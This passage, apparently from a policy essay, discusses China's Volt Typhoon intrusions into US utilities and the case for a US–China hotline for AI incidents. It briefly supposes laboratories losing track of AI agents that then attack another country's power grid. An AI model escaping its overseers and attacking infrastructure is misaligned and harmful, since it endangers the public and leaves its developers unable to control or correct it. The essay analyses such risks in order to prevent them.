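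In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to move into operational technology to disrupt it in a crisis or war.

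One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and water. The security company Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. They had taken data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help an attacker do physical damage.

Volt Typhoon was hard to notice because it relied mainly on stolen logins and on tools already present on its victims' computers. Its known operations are not evidence of AI-enabled attacks, and nobody has shown that it cut off power or water. But AI agents could speed up the slow work of finding ways into networks and studying the systems inside them.

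China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang that American agencies had misrepresented to win larger budgets. The American attribution is better supported than this argument implies, because the agencies published technical details, allied governments endorsed the findings and Microsoft had reached the same conclusion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the operation at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. That report relies on unnamed sources describing an ambiguous conversation, so it adds only slightly to the evidence.

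Volt Typhoon gives Americans reason to fear that China could abuse the incident line. China could attack the US grid at the start of a war, then call Washington and blame a runaway AI agent to gain a few hours. Chinese officials can reasonably fear the same trick from the United States, which they accuse of breaking into China's infrastructure. Both governments therefore have good reason to verify what they are told on a call, but the risk doesn't justify going without a line, because either government could make the same false excuse in public.

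The wish to stay ahead is another obstacle to cooperation. In June, Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump has refused to slow development because that would help China catch up. A government can compete on AI and still want to prevent dangerous incidents, but it will be reluctant to share anything that helps its rival advance faster. That could include the methods for testing models before release that Bessent himself proposed exchanging, because a good test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to improve that ability.

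If China and the United States each promised to keep AI agents out of the other's power grid, neither could confirm that the other had complied. Inspectors cannot tell a defensive agent from an offensive one by looking at it, since both search for flaws. Volt Typhoon spent five years in some networks, which shows how long a breach of such a promise might go unnoticed.

### Agreements that could survive distrust

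An agreement has the best chance if each side benefits from keeping it even when the other cheats, and if violations would soon become obvious. An agreement to notify the other country about one's own runaway AI agents comes closest to meeting both conditions. A government whose laboratory has lost track of an agent has a reason to give notice, because it wants the victim to know that nobody ordered the attack. Companies may be less willing, since reporting exposes them to lawsuits, so each government would have to require them to report.

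Regular test calls and a published duty office for each country would also survive mutual suspicion. They reveal no secrets, and an unanswered test call shows that the line does not work. Sharing the facts needed to block an attack is somewhat harder but still realistic, because the victim can check most of them against its own records. Private companies already go further. Calif, for example, reported the WeChat flaw to Tencent without waiting for the two governments to reach an agreement.

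The promise to keep humans in military decisions has lasted because it demands almost nothing of either side and neither can verify that the other is keeping it. It may be of some use within each country's armed forces, where an officer could cite it when objecting to an automated order.

China and the United States are unlikely to agree on limits to how capable models may become. Trump rejects constraints on development, Beijing also puts innovation first, and neither government could easily detect a secret training run. A ban on preparing attacks against infrastructure would be even less likely to work, since each government believes the other is already preparing them. Wang describes the hotline as a way to deal with crashes without restricting the race, and for now the two governments could keep to little more than that.
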